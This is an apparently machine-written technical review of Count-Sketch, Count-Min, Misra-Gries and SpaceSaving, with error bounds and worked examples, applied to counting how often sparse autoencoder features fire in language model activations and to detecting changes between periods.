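# Count-Sketch Summaries for Tracking Features in Neural Network Activations

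## Features, dictionaries and the stream a monitor has to count

Count-Sketch is a randomised data structure that keeps approximate counts of a very large number of different items in a small table. It is one of a family of methods called sketches, which keep a small summary of a long list of numbers, update it as data arrive, and use it to estimate individual entries. Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton introduced Count-Sketch in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2002) with search engines in mind. A search engine receives too many different queries to keep a counter for each, but its operator wants to know which were the most frequent after a single pass over the stream.

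A large neural network poses a similar counting problem. As a language model reads text, thousands or millions of internal features switch on and off. People who study or supervise the model want to know which ones fire, how often, and whether the pattern has changed over time. How well Count-Sketch would work here depends on what the features are and how unevenly they fire.

### Activation vectors, features and latents

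A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token a layer produces a list of *d* numbers, the activation vector. A single position in that list rarely has a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron of a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore wrote the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

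$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **v**ᵢ is a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength with which direction *i* is present for this token. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers usually model it as one such direction with a strength. A dictionary is a learned set of *m* directions, where *m* is usually much larger than *d*. When *m* exceeds *d*, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term superposition for storing more features than dimensions. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a read-out along one feature's direction also picks up other features active on the same input.

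The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns an activation vector into *m* strengths and rebuilds the vector from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps nearly all the strengths at exactly zero for any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had 1,048,576 dictionary entries and the largest had 33,554,432. In all three, fewer than 300 entries were active on the average token.

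An entry in an SAE's dictionary may or may not correspond to a property that the network represents, so it needs its own name. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls the entry a "latent" to avoid overloading the word "feature", though many papers, including that of Templeton and colleagues, use "feature" for both. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, find at least three senses of the word: a direction that an SAE returns, a component on which the network's later computation depends, and a property of the data itself. These can differ widely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with known features in which SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, the most frequent ones. How much even a perfect count of a latent reveals about the network therefore depends on how well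 the latent matches something real, and better counting does not improve that match.

### From text to a count vector

A latent fires on a token when its strength on that token is above zero, and its firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires. Nearly all strengths are zero, so the dictionary's output for a token can be written as a short list of pairs, each containing a latent's number and its strength. When the model runs over a long text, these lists, placed end to end, form a stream of updates.

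In an example with invented numbers, the first of three tokens activates feature 17 with strength 2.0 and feature 902 with strength 0.5. The second activates only feature 17, with strength 1.0. The third activates feature 17 with strength 0.4 and feature 40,311 with strength 6.0. Adding 1 each time a feature activates gives the count vector, a list of length *m* with 3 in position 17, 1 in positions 902 and 40,311, and 0 everywhere else. Adding the strengths instead gives 3.4 in position 17, 0.5 in position 902 and 6.0 in position 40,311, so the largest entry now belongs to feature 40,311 rather than feature 17.

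Both tallies have drawbacks. Counting firings gives the faintest activation the same weight as the strongest, although faint activations are less trustworthy. Templeton and colleagues found that their features became less specific as strength fell, so that the Golden Gate Bridge feature appeared to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They also observed that setting strengths below a threshold to zero can make the weak end more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A monitor that counts firings would benefit from applying such a threshold first, but its counts would then depend on where the designer sets it. Summing strengths avoids that choice, but a few tokens with strong activations can dominate the total. Summing also assumes that strengths are never negative, as in a standard SAE. In the network that Mack and colleagues built, features take both signs, so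 positive and negative strengths would cancel in a plain sum, even though the two sides of a feature mostly correspond to unrelated concepts. Mack and colleagues split each such feature into two before interpreting it, and a counter would have to do the same.

### What one may want to know from the counts

The simplest query is for the count of one named feature. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and companies have begun to build monitors on SAE output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says that the Japanese firm Rakuten deployed classifiers that use SAE features to detect personal information in text. Such a classifier labels a given piece of text, whereas a count vector describes a whole stretch of traffic. People who train SAEs already check firing rates routinely. *Llama Scope* (2024), which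 presents a collection of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, treats around 10% of latents staying silent over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory, and sets a target of less than 2% for latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

Someone monitoring a model may not know in advance which feature to look for, and may want the *k* features that fired most. An approximate method cannot guarantee exactly those *k*. If *k* is 100 and the features at ranks 100 and 101 differ by a single firing, even a small error can swap them. Charikar and colleagues therefore require only that every item on the returned list have a count above (1 − ε) times that of the true *k*-th item, where ε is a given tolerance. This is accurate enough for monitoring, since nobody is likely to act on a difference of one firing.

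To compare two periods, such as the weeks before and after a model update, a monitor looks for the features whose counts changed most. Charikar and colleagues also handle this for the largest absolute change, but leave the largest percentage change as an open problem. The difference matters for features. A feature that goes from 100 firings to 10,000 has grown a hundredfold, but its change of 9,900 is smaller than the change of 50,000 from a 0.1% drift in a feature that fires 50 million times. Ranking by absolute change puts the drift first, though a safety team might care more about the hundredfold growth.

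Finally, a monitor may need to count pairs of features, because two features can start to fire together while each still fires at its normal rate, and their individual counts would not show the change. The monitor can do this by treating each pair as an item. A dictionary of 2²⁰ features has about 550 billion possible pairs, and a token with 50 active features produces 1,225 pair updates, compared with 50 updates for single features.

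### Exact counters and shared counters

The simplest way to store a count vector is an array with one counter per feature. An update for feature 17 adds 1 to counter 17, every count is exact, and subtracting last week's array from this week's gives the change in every count. For a million features the array takes a few megabytes, which is little for a machine that can run a language model, and existing tools don't use sketches. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for dictionaries that span several layers, divides the features among parallel workers. Each worker makes one pass over a stream of, for example, 10 million tokens and keeps the text that activates its features most strongly.

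That is a serious argument against using a sketch to count single features of one dictionary. A sketch is easier to justify when the count vector is far longer, as with pairs of features, or when someone wants a separate count vector for every layer, customer or hour.

One way to save memory is to count features exactly on a random 1% of the tokens and multiply the counts by 100. This works well for common features, but a feature that fired 100 times in the full stream will appear in the sample once on average, and often not at all.

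Hashing saves memory differently, by making features share counters. A hash function maps each feature number to one of *b* counters, called buckets. The mapping looks random, but a given feature always goes to the same bucket, so the monitor doesn't need to store a table of assignments. With 4,096 buckets and 2²⁰ features, an average of 256 features share each bucket. Suppose a feature that fired 100 times shares a bucket with one that fired 50,000 times, and no other feature in the bucket fired. The counter is then 50,100, and the two features' counts can't be recovered from it. Count-Sketch reduces this error, called collision error, by giving each feature a random plus or minus sign, so that the contributions of the other features in a bucket tend to cancel, and by keeping *t* rows of buckets, each with a different hash function.

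Features are in one respect easier to sketch than search queries. The table doesn't store the queries themselves, so a search engine has to keep a separate list of candidates while the stream goes by. Features are numbered from 1 to *m*, so an operator can look up every one afterwards. Charikar and colleagues argue that their algorithm has an advantage over sampling because it stores only *k* items from the stream, which saves a lot of space when items are long strings. This advantage is smaller for features, because a feature number in a dictionary of 2²⁰ entries takes only 20 bits.

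### Two literatures without a published link

Searches up to December 2026 found no published system that runs Count-Sketch on dictionary features, though a company may have built one without publishing it. Three related works use Count-Sketch or hashing for other purposes, and none of them counts how often features fire. *Compressing Gradient Optimizers via Count-Sketches* (2019) uses Count-Sketch to store the auxiliary quantities that a training algorithm keeps alongside a model's weights. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to signals at a language model's output layer to trace behaviour back to training data. Mack and colleagues use hashing inside the network to compute each feature's direction from its number, so that no dictionary has to be stored in memory.

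The error bounds for Count-Sketch are published theorems about streams in general, and the firing rates of SAE latents are published measurements. But any figure for a sketch's error on these latents is a calculation that combines the two, and it requires a concrete case.

### Skewed counts and a running example

Counts are heavy-tailed when a few items have very large counts but the many rare items together still make up a noticeable share of the total. The standard description is Zipf's law, under which the item of rank *i* has a count proportional to 1/*i*ᶻ. The larger the exponent *z*, the faster counts fall with rank. At *z* = 0 all items are equally common. At *z* = 0.5 the item of rank 100 has a tenth of the top item's count, and at *z* = 1 it has a hundredth.

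The running example is a dictionary of 2²⁰ features observed over 10⁸ tokens. The feature of rank *i* fires on a fraction 0.5/*i* of the tokens, so *z* = 1.

| Rank | Firing rate | Expected firings in 10⁸ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 50,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| 1,048,576 | about 0.0000005 | about 48 |

The rates sum to 0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2²⁰), or about 7.2 active features per token, which gives about 720 million updates in all. The top thousand features account for roughly 52% of the updates, and the features ranked below 500,000, more than half the dictionary, for about 5%.

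The figures are round but based on published work. The dictionary is the same size as the smallest one of Templeton and colleagues, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives firing rates over the same number of tokens. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 for the middle ranks.

Real dictionaries often have many more active features than the example. The Llama Scope SAEs have 50 per token, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet have up to nearly 300. Raising the top rate from 0.5 does not close this gap, because even at the maximum of 1, where the top feature fires on every token, the same rule gives only 14.4 active features. A dictionary of this size with 50 active features must therefore have a flatter curve somewhere, with more features firing often. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial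 data, sets *z* = 0.5 and has 34 active features per input.

The measured firing rates of rare features fall faster than the power law. *Progressive Coding* measured rates on 10⁵ tokens, too few to reliably estimate the rates of features that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. In the running example, these include all features below rank 50,000. But longer samples also suggest a thinner tail. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary, and about 65% in their largest, never fired in 10⁷ tokens, whereas even the rarest feature in the running example would fire about five times in that many tokens.

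## The Count-Sketch algorithm and its error bound, 1996–2005

Before Count-Sketch, Alon, Matias and Szegedy used random signs in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (1996) to estimate the sum of the squared counts in a stream, which measures how uneven the counts are. Computing this sum exactly takes one counter per item. The number of counters in their method depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of items. Charikar and colleagues adapted the same kind of counter to estimate individual counts.

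### One counter with random signs

The method gives each item *i* a random sign *s*(*i*), either +1 or −1, and keeps one running total *Z*, which starts at zero. Each time item *i* arrives, the program adds *s*(*i*) to the total. If item *i* arrives *c*ᵢ times, the total at the end is

$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s(i)\,c_i$$

*Z*² is the sum of the squared counts plus cross terms, each of which contains the product of two different items' signs. That product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the cross terms average to zero and the average value of *Z*² is the sum of the squared counts. A single value of *Z*² can still be far from this sum, so Alon and colleagues average 16/λ² independent copies of *Z*², where λ is the relative error they tolerate, and take the median of several such averages to make a large error unlikely.

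The same total can also give an estimate of any single count. Multiplying *Z* by the item's own sign gives

$$s(i)\,Z = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s(i)\,s(j)\,c_j$$

because *s*(*i*)² = 1. Every term in the sum on the right averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all choices of signs is the true count. For one particular choice of signs, however, the typical error is the square root of the summed squared counts of all the other items. In the running example of 2²⁰ features and 10⁸ tokens, this is about 64 million, while the feature of rank 1,000 fired only 50,000 times.

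Averaging the estimates from *t* independent counters divides the typical error by √*t*. Reducing the error to 5,000, a tenth of that feature's count, would take about 164 million counters for a dictionary of one million features, and every firing would have to update all of them.

### Rows, buckets and the median

With a single counter, the most frequent items distort every estimate. Charikar and colleagues replace each counter with a row of *b* buckets, so that a frequent item distorts only the estimates for items that share its bucket.

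1. Choose *t* rows of *b* buckets each, and set every bucket to zero. For each row *r*, choose at random a hash function *h*ᵣ that maps each feature number to a bucket, and another function *s*ᵣ that maps each feature number to +1 or −1.
2. When feature *i* fires, go through the rows and add *s*ᵣ(*i*) to bucket *h*ᵣ(*i*) of row *r*.
3. To estimate the count of feature *i*, read its bucket in each row, multiply the value by *s*ᵣ(*i*), and take the median of the *t* results.

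If *T*[*r*, *a*] is the value in bucket *a* of row *r*, the estimate is

$$\hat{c}_i = \operatorname{median}_{r}\; s_r(i)\,T[r, h_r(i)]$$

In the running example, where 7.2 features fire on the average token, a table with five rows needs about 36 additions per token. To sum strengths instead of counting firings, the monitor adds the strength multiplied by the sign.

The functions must behave randomly without taking up much memory. Charikar and colleagues require only pairwise independence, meaning that for any two different features, a function's two outputs are independent and each is uniformly distributed. Two features then share a bucket in a given row with probability 1/*b*, and their signs agree half the time. A program can come very close to pairwise independence by multiplying the feature number by a random number, adding another, and taking remainders, so it needs to store only a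 couple of numbers per function.

Search queries, unlike numbered features, also require a running list of the *k* items with the highest counts so far. If an arriving item is on the list, the program adds 1 to its count there. Otherwise, the program estimates the item's count from the table. If the estimate exceeds the smallest count on the list, the new item replaces the item with that count.

### Mean and variance of one row

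The estimate from a single row has the same form as the estimate from the single counter, except that only the features in the same bucket contribute to the error. Write *I*ᵢⱼ for a number that is 1 if features *i* and *j* share a bucket in this row and 0 if they don't. The row's estimate is

$$X_i = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}\, s(i)\,s(j)\,c_j$$

The signs are independent of the bucket assignments, and the product *s*(*i*)*s*(*j*) averages to zero when *i* ≠ *j*. The average of *X*ᵢ is therefore *c*ᵢ, so a single row gives an unbiased estimate.

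The variance is the average of the squared error. Squaring the sum produces a term *I*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼ² for each other feature *j*, because the squared signs equal 1. It also produces cross terms for pairs of other features *j* and *l*, each containing *s*(*j*)*s*(*l*), and these average to zero. Since *I*ᵢⱼ equals 1 with chance 1/*b*,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_i) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j^2$$

This calculation involves only products of two different signs, so pairwise independence is enough. Alon and colleagues needed independence among any four signs because the variance of *Z*² involves products of four signs.

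With 4,096 buckets, the standard deviation of one row's estimate in the running example is 64 million divided by 64, or about one million. That is still twenty times the count of the feature of rank 1,000, but it overstates the error in a typical row. About 61% of the variance comes from collisions with the most frequent feature, which happen in only one row in 4,096 but produce an error of 50 million. One such collision would badly distort an average over rows, but the median stays close to the true count as long as more than half the row estimates do.

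### A worked example with six features

Suppose six features, A to F, have fired 1,000, 400, 50, 20, 5 and 1 times, and a monitor has recorded the firings in three rows of four buckets. The table below shows which features share a bucket with C and with F.

| Row | C's bucket | Estimate of C | F's bucket | Estimate of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and D, opposite signs | 50 − 20 = 30 | F and A, opposite signs | 1 − 1,000 = −999 |
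| 2 | C and A, same sign | 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 | F and B, same sign | 1 + 400 = 401 |
| 3 | C alone | 50 | F and E, same sign | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Median | | 50 | | 6 |

In row 1, suppose F has sign +1 and A has sign −1. A's firings lower their shared bucket by 1,000 and F's single firing raises it by 1, leaving −999. The monitor multiplies this value by each feature's sign, which gives an estimate of −999 for F and 999 for A, just 1 less than A's true count.

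The median for C is correct even though one of its three row estimates is off by 1,000. The mean would have been about 377. This result is partly luck, because with four buckets C has only a 9/16 chance of avoiding both A and B in a given row.

An error that matters little for a common feature can exceed a rare feature's true count. F fired once, and its median estimate is 6. The error of 5 firings is smaller than the error of 20 in C's first row, but it makes the estimate six times the true count. A's estimates in the first two rows are 999 and 1,050, so its median lies between those values whatever its estimate in row 3, and is at most 5% too high.

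### The 2002 proof

Charikar and colleagues prove a bound on the error that holds for all items at once. The bound leaves out the *k* most frequent items, where *k* is a number that the designer chooses. The tail norm is the square root of the summed squared counts of all the other items, and the error scale γ is the tail norm divided by √*b*:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j>k} c_j^2}{b}}$$

The items are numbered from most to least frequent, so *j* > *k* refers to every item outside the top *k*. The proof uses three events, each defined for one item *i* and one row.

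If *b* is at least 8*k*, then with probability at least 7/8, none of the *k* most frequent items, other than *i* itself, falls into *i*'s bucket. Each of these items falls there with probability 1/*b*, so the probability that at least one does is at most *k*/*b*, which is at most 1/8.

The *small variance* condition holds when the squared counts of the less frequent items in *i*'s bucket add up to at most 8γ². The sum averages γ², since each of these items lands in the bucket with chance 1/*b*. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds eight times its average with chance at most 1/8.

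*Small deviation.* Once the buckets are fixed, only the signs are random, and the variance of the estimate is at most the sum of the squared counts of the other items in the bucket. By Chebyshev's inequality, the squared error exceeds eight times the variance with probability at most 1/8.

Each event fails with chance at most 1/8, so all three hold with chance at least 5/8. When they do, no top item is in the bucket, the variance is at most 8γ², and the squared error is at most 8 × 8γ² = 64γ², so the row's estimate is within 8γ of the true count.

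One row's estimate is within 8γ of the true count with probability at least 5/8, which is too low to be useful, but the rows are independent. If more than half of the estimates are within that range, so is their median. The chance that this condition fails falls exponentially with the number of rows, *t*. With *t* proportional to log(*n*/δ), where *n* is the length of the stream, the estimate for one item at one position in the stream fails with probability at most δ/*n*. Adding these probabilities over all *n* positions gives a total failure probability of at most δ. A monitor that looks up its *m* features only at the end can replace *n* with *m*.

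The probability comes entirely from the random choice of hash functions. The theorem therefore holds for any text chosen without knowledge of those functions.

For the running example, a row of 4,096 buckets allows *k* = 512. The tail norm is then about 2.2 million, and γ is about 34,500. γ is far below the standard deviation of one million because it leaves out the rare collisions with very frequent features. The guaranteed error of 8γ is about 276,000, so the guarantee is useful only for features that fired well over 276,000 times, such as the feature of rank 100, which fired 500,000 times.

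The bound on single counts also yields a guarantee for lists of the most frequent items. If every estimate is within 8γ, two items whose counts differ by more than 16γ come out in the right order. Charikar and colleagues therefore require 16γ to be at most ε times the count of the *k*-th item, which together with *b* ≥ 8*k* leads to

$$b \;\ge\; 8\max\!\left(k,\; \frac{32\sum_{j>k} c_j^2}{(\varepsilon\, c_k)^2}\right)$$

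The returned list then meets the (1 − ε) requirement and also includes every item with a count of at least (1 + ε)*c*ₖ.

Taken literally, the formula requires about 2.5 million buckets per row for the top 100 features of the running example with ε = 0.1, more than twice the total number of features. A standard Chernoff bound, applied to the 5/8 in the proof, requires about 570 rows to cover all 2²⁰ features with a 1% chance of failure. An exact array would be much smaller than this table. The proof is more useful for showing how the error scales. Quadrupling the number of buckets at least halves γ, and the top *k* items do not affect the bound, however often they fire. Charikar and colleagues also work out the bound for Zipf-distributed counts, and later authors tightened it.

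### Adding and subtracting sketches

Every bucket is a sum of signed counts, so the table is a linear function of the count vector. If two tables have the same dimensions and use the same hash functions, adding them bucket by bucket gives exactly the table that a single monitor would have built from both streams. Several machines can each sketch part of a model's traffic and combine the results, or an operator can store one table per hour and add 24 of them to get the table for a day.

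Subtracting one table from the other gives a sketch of the differences between the two count vectors. In the six-feature example, suppose C fires 150 times in the following week and the other features fire as often as before. C's bucket in row 2, which it shares with A, changes by 100 in absolute value. A's thousand firings cancel, so the estimate of C's change from row 2 is exact, even though that row gave the worst estimate of C's count.

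The same error bound applies to estimates of change, with differences in place of counts. A feature that fires often but at a steady rate therefore adds much less error to an estimate of change than to an estimate of a count. In the running example, if tokens were independent and no firing rate had changed, the count of the top feature would typically differ by about 7,000 between two periods of 10⁸ tokens. The standard deviation of a difference estimated from one row of 4,096 buckets would be a little under 600 firings, compared with one million for a count, so a feature that went from 100 firings to 10,000 would be clearly visible. The figure of 600 is a best case, because a single long document can set off the same feature thousands of times and genuine changes in common features add further error.

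If the second period contains 10% more tokens than the first, the operator should multiply the earlier table by 1.1 before subtracting, or nearly every feature will appear to have increased. Each feature number must also refer to the same feature in both periods. If a developer trains a new dictionary after updating the model, feature 17 in the new dictionary may be unrelated to feature 17 in the old one, and the difference between their counts would then be meaningless.

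The difference table gives an estimate for any given feature, but it doesn't list the features that changed. Charikar and colleagues solve this with a second pass over the data. In the first pass, the program subtracts the sign of each item in the earlier stream and adds the sign of each item in the later one. In the second pass, it looks up each item as it arrives, keeps the *l* items with the largest estimated changes, and counts those items exactly in both streams. An item that drops out of this set never returns, so the counts for the items that remain are complete. The program then reports the *k* remaining items with the largest exact changes.

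For a dictionary of a million features, the operator can instead look up every feature number in the difference table. This avoids a second pass, which would require storing the features' activations or running the model again, but the reported changes are still estimates.

Looking up all 550 billion candidate pairs of features is slow. *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data* (Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou, 2009) describes a faster search that keeps additional sketches for ranges of item numbers. The search splits any range with a high total into smaller ranges until it reaches single items, but it works only if no item has a negative count. In a difference table, a large increase and a large decrease in the same range can cancel, so the search would miss both. Monitoring changes in pairs therefore requires a second pass or a shorter list of candidates, such as pairs that include a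 feature of special concern.

### Count-Min

In *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (2003; journal version 2005), Cormode and Muthukrishnan proposed a simpler table called the Count-Min sketch. It also has rows of buckets and one bucket hash per row, but no signs. Each time a feature fires, it adds 1 to its bucket in every row. Other features that share a bucket can only increase its value, so the smallest of a feature's buckets is the best estimate of its count and is never below the true count.

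Count-Min's error bound has a shorter proof. With *b* buckets in a row, the other features add on average at most *S*/*b* to a given feature's bucket, where *S* is the sum of all counts. By Markov's inequality, the chance that they add more than *e* times this average (*e* ≈ 2.718) is at most 1/*e*. The estimate is the minimum across *t* rows, so it exceeds the true count by more than this amount only if every row does, which has chance at most *e*⁻ᵗ. Therefore *e*/ε buckets per row and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, are enough to keep the error for any one feature within ε*S* with a failure chance of at most δ. Five rows give a failure chance below 1%. Cormode and Muthukrishnan note that the constant in their space bound is below 3, while the one in the Count-Sketch analysis is at least 256.

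Count-Min reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but its error bound is ε times the sum of the counts. The Count-Sketch bound is ε times the square root of the summed squares, which is never larger and can be much smaller. Suppose 2²⁰ features fire *c* times each and share 4,096 buckets. Each bucket receives an average of 256 features, so the Count-Min estimate of a feature is too high by about 256*c* in every row, and taking the minimum removes little of this error. In Count-Sketch, the random signs make the contributions largely cancel, and the typical error in one row is 16*c*.

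The running example lies between this case and one in which a few features account for nearly all firings. The features below rank 512 add about 93,000 firings to each Count-Min bucket on average, but they typically shift a Count-Sketch bucket by γ, or about 34,500, in either direction. In the six-feature example, the two methods give the same estimates. Without signs, C's buckets contain 70, 1,050 and 50 and F's contain 1,001, 401 and 6, so the minimums are 50 and 6, which match Count-Sketch's medians.

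Count-Min's one-sided error is useful for alarms. If an operator wants to know whether a feature has fired more than 100,000 times, a Count-Min estimate below 100,000 proves that it has not, whereas a Count-Sketch estimate below 100,000 could be too low. Count-Min tables can also be subtracted, but the differences can be negative, so taking the minimum no longer works. Cormode and Muthukrishnan use the median instead, which allows error in both directions and makes the bound three times as large.

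### Keeping counters only for frequent items

Both sketches spread every feature's count over shared buckets. Counter-based summaries instead keep a short list of features, each with its own counter, and discard the rest.

Misra and Gries published the oldest of these methods in 1982. It keeps a list of up to *M* items, each with a counter. If an arriving item is on the list, its counter goes up by 1. If it isn't and the list has room, the item is added with a count of 1. If it isn't and the list is full, every counter goes down by 1, and items that reach zero are removed. Each such reduction cancels the new arrival and one earlier arrival of each of the *M* listed items, so *n* arrivals cause fewer than *n*/*M* reductions. A count is therefore too low by less than *n*/*M*, and it is never too high.

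In 2005, Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi introduced an alternative called SpaceSaving in *Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*. When the list is full, a new item replaces the item with the smallest count and starts at that count plus 1. The stream A, A, B, C, A, with a list of two places, shows how this differs from Misra-Gries. Both methods have A at 2 and B at 1 when C arrives. Misra-Gries then lowers both counts by 1, which removes B, and finishes with A at 2, one too low. SpaceSaving replaces B with C at a count of 2, one too high, and finishes with the correct count of 3 for A.

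Berinde, Cormode and colleagues proved a better bound for both methods in *Space-optimal Heavy Hitters with Strong Error Bounds*. With *M* counters, the error is at most the summed counts of all items outside the top *k*, divided by *M* − *k*, for any *k* below *M*. As with Count-Sketch, the bound excludes the counts of the most frequent items. It also covers items that are not on the list, whose estimates are zero. In the running example, 4,096 counters limit the error to about 106,000, so roughly the top 470 features are certain to be on the list. This limit doesn't depend on chance, and it is lower than the 276,000 that the 2002 proof gives for a Count-Sketch with 4,096 buckets in each of hundreds of rows.

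| Summary | Direction of error | What the error depends on | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-Sketch | Either | Summed squares of the tail counts | Yes |
| Count-Min | Never too low | Sum of the counts | Yes, with the median |
| Misra-Gries | Never too high | Sum of the tail counts | No |
| SpaceSaving | Never too low for a listed item | Sum of the tail counts | No |

Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou compared these methods on 10 million packets of web traffic, a day's worth from a router in a major network. They looked for all items above a threshold share of the traffic, which they varied from 0.01% to 1%. In the running example, 0.01% of the updates is about 72,000 firings, and about 690 features fire at least that often. SpaceSaving found every frequent item and reported no false positives. Misra-Gries also found them all but reported many false positives. At the lowest threshold,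 SpaceSaving used about 400 kilobytes in one implementation and 700 in a faster one.

The four-row sketches found nearly all the frequent items but used several megabytes at low thresholds. The fastest of them was five to ten times slower than the fastest counter-based method. Count-Sketch had the slowest updates because it computes more hash functions. It also reported the most false positives on this data, though the order was reversed on some other datasets.

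The gap in memory would probably be smaller for dictionary features, because the sketches in the experiment included extra tables for searching through ranges, which a monitor of numbered features doesn't need. At the lowest threshold, a single table had four rows of 20,000 buckets. With four bytes per bucket, it would take up 320 kilobytes, about the same as SpaceSaving, though the difference in speed would remain. For a monitor that only needs the most frequent features of a single stream, the experiment and the proof by Berinde and colleagues both support using SpaceSaving over either sketch.

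Counter-based summaries are much weaker at detecting change. An operator can compare two SpaceSaving lists only for features that are on both. With 4,096 counters, a feature that goes from 100 firings one week to 10,000 the next may be missing from both lists, since both counts are far below the guaranteed level of 106,000. The difference between two Count-Sketch tables would still include this change, as would the difference between two exact arrays.

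## What skewed counts do to the error, 2002–2023

Count-Sketch has the same error scale γ for common and rare items. In a skewed stream, γ is small compared with the largest counts, so the estimates for common items are good. But most items have counts far below γ, so their estimates are mostly noise. If the counts follow Zipf's law, we can work out roughly how common an item must be for its estimate to be useful.

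### The tail norm under Zipf's law

Suppose the item of rank *i* has a count of *c*/*i*ᶻ. The squared tail norm is then *c*² times the sum of 1/*j*²ᶻ over the ranks from *k* + 1 to *m*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives, for *m* much larger than *k*,

$$\sum_{j=k+1}^{m}\frac{c^2}{j^{2z}} \;\approx\; \begin{cases} c^2\,m^{1-2z}/(1-2z) & \text{if } z<\tfrac12 \\ c^2\,\ln(m/k) & \text{if } z=\tfrac12 \\ c^2\,k^{1-2z}/(2z-1) & \text{if } z>\tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

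The dividing line is at *z* = 1/2 because every doubling of rank then contributes the same amount to the noise. The ranks from *r* to 2*r* contain about *r* items, each with a squared count of roughly *c*²/*r*²ᶻ, so together they contribute about *c*²*r*¹⁻²ᶻ. At *z* = 1 each doubling contributes half as much as the one before, so the items just outside the top *k* account for most of the noise, and a million extra rare items would barely change it. At *z* = 1/4 each doubling contributes about 1.4 times as much as the one before, and the rarest items produce most of the noise because there are so many of them.

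Charikar and colleagues substitute these sums into their requirement on the number of buckets, treating the tolerance ε as a constant. The requirement then depends on the squared tail norm divided by the squared count of the *k*-th item. The table gives their results, without constant factors, next to a direct calculation of that ratio for the top 100 of 2²⁰ items.

| Exponent | Buckets per row, up to a constant | Ratio for *k* = 100, *m* = 2²⁰ |
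|---|---|---|
| *z* < 1/2 | *m*¹⁻²ᶻ*k*²ᶻ | about 20,300 at *z* = 1/4 |
| *z* = 1/2 | *k* log *m* | about 925 |
| *z* > 1/2 | *k* | about 100 at *z* = 1 |

When the tail norm determines the number of buckets, finding the top 100 items to the same relative accuracy takes about nine times as many buckets at *z* = 1/2 as at *z* = 1, and about 200 times as many at *z* = 1/4. The change at 1/2 is more gradual than the three cases suggest, because the constant 1/(2*z* − 1) grows as *z* approaches 1/2 from above. At *z* = 0.55 the ratio is about 600, much closer to its value at 1/2 than at 1.

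Flatter counts also require a longer list of candidates. An item that wrongly ranks above the true *k*-th item must have a count of at least (1 − ε)*c*ₖ, so a list of *k*/(1 − ε)^(1/*z*) items will include all of the true top *k*. For *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 112 items at *z* = 1, 124 at *z* = 1/2 and 153 at *z* = 1/4. A second pass over the data can count the listed items exactly and pick out the top 100.

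Charikar and colleagues compare these requirements with those of a random sample large enough to contain the top *k* items. At *z* = 1/2, the expected number of distinct items in the sample grows as √(*km*), while the number of buckets in a row grows as *k* log *m*, and both have a further logarithmic factor. For the top 100 of 2²⁰ items, √(*km*) is 10,240 and *k* ln *m* is about 1,390. Above *z* = 1, the bound for sampling is smaller, since a sample from a very skewed stream consists mostly of repeats. The comparison favours sampling because the sample only has to contain the top items somewhere, while the sketch has to produce a list whose length is proportional to *k*.

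### Where the noise exceeds the count

The same formulas show how far down the ranking a sketch remains useful. For *z* above 1/2, setting *k* equal to the number of buckets *b* gives γ ≈ *c*/(*b*ᶻ√(2*z* − 1)), which is close to the count of the item of rank *b*. The next table is calculated from these formulas, not taken from published measurements. It assumes a million items and rows of 1,000 buckets, and excludes the 1,000 most frequent items from γ.

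| Exponent | γ as a multiple of the top count | Rank at which the count equals γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | about 145 |
| 1 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.000022 | about 1,260 |

At *z* = 0.25, the noise in a single row exceeds the count of even the most frequent item. Between *z* = 1 and *z* = 1.5, γ falls by a factor of 45, but the rank in the last column hardly changes because the counts of rare items fall almost as fast. Once *z* is well above 1/2, extra skew makes the estimates of common items much more precise but lets the sketch track few additional items. Tracking twice as many items takes about twice as many buckets.

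### Count-Min on skewed streams

Skew helps Count-Min as well, but only at higher exponents. The general bound for Count-Min uses a number of buckets proportional to 1/ε to keep the error within ε*S*, where *S* is the sum of all counts. In *Summarizing and Mining Skewed Data Streams* (2005), Cormode and Muthukrishnan show that for Zipf counts the required space is of order

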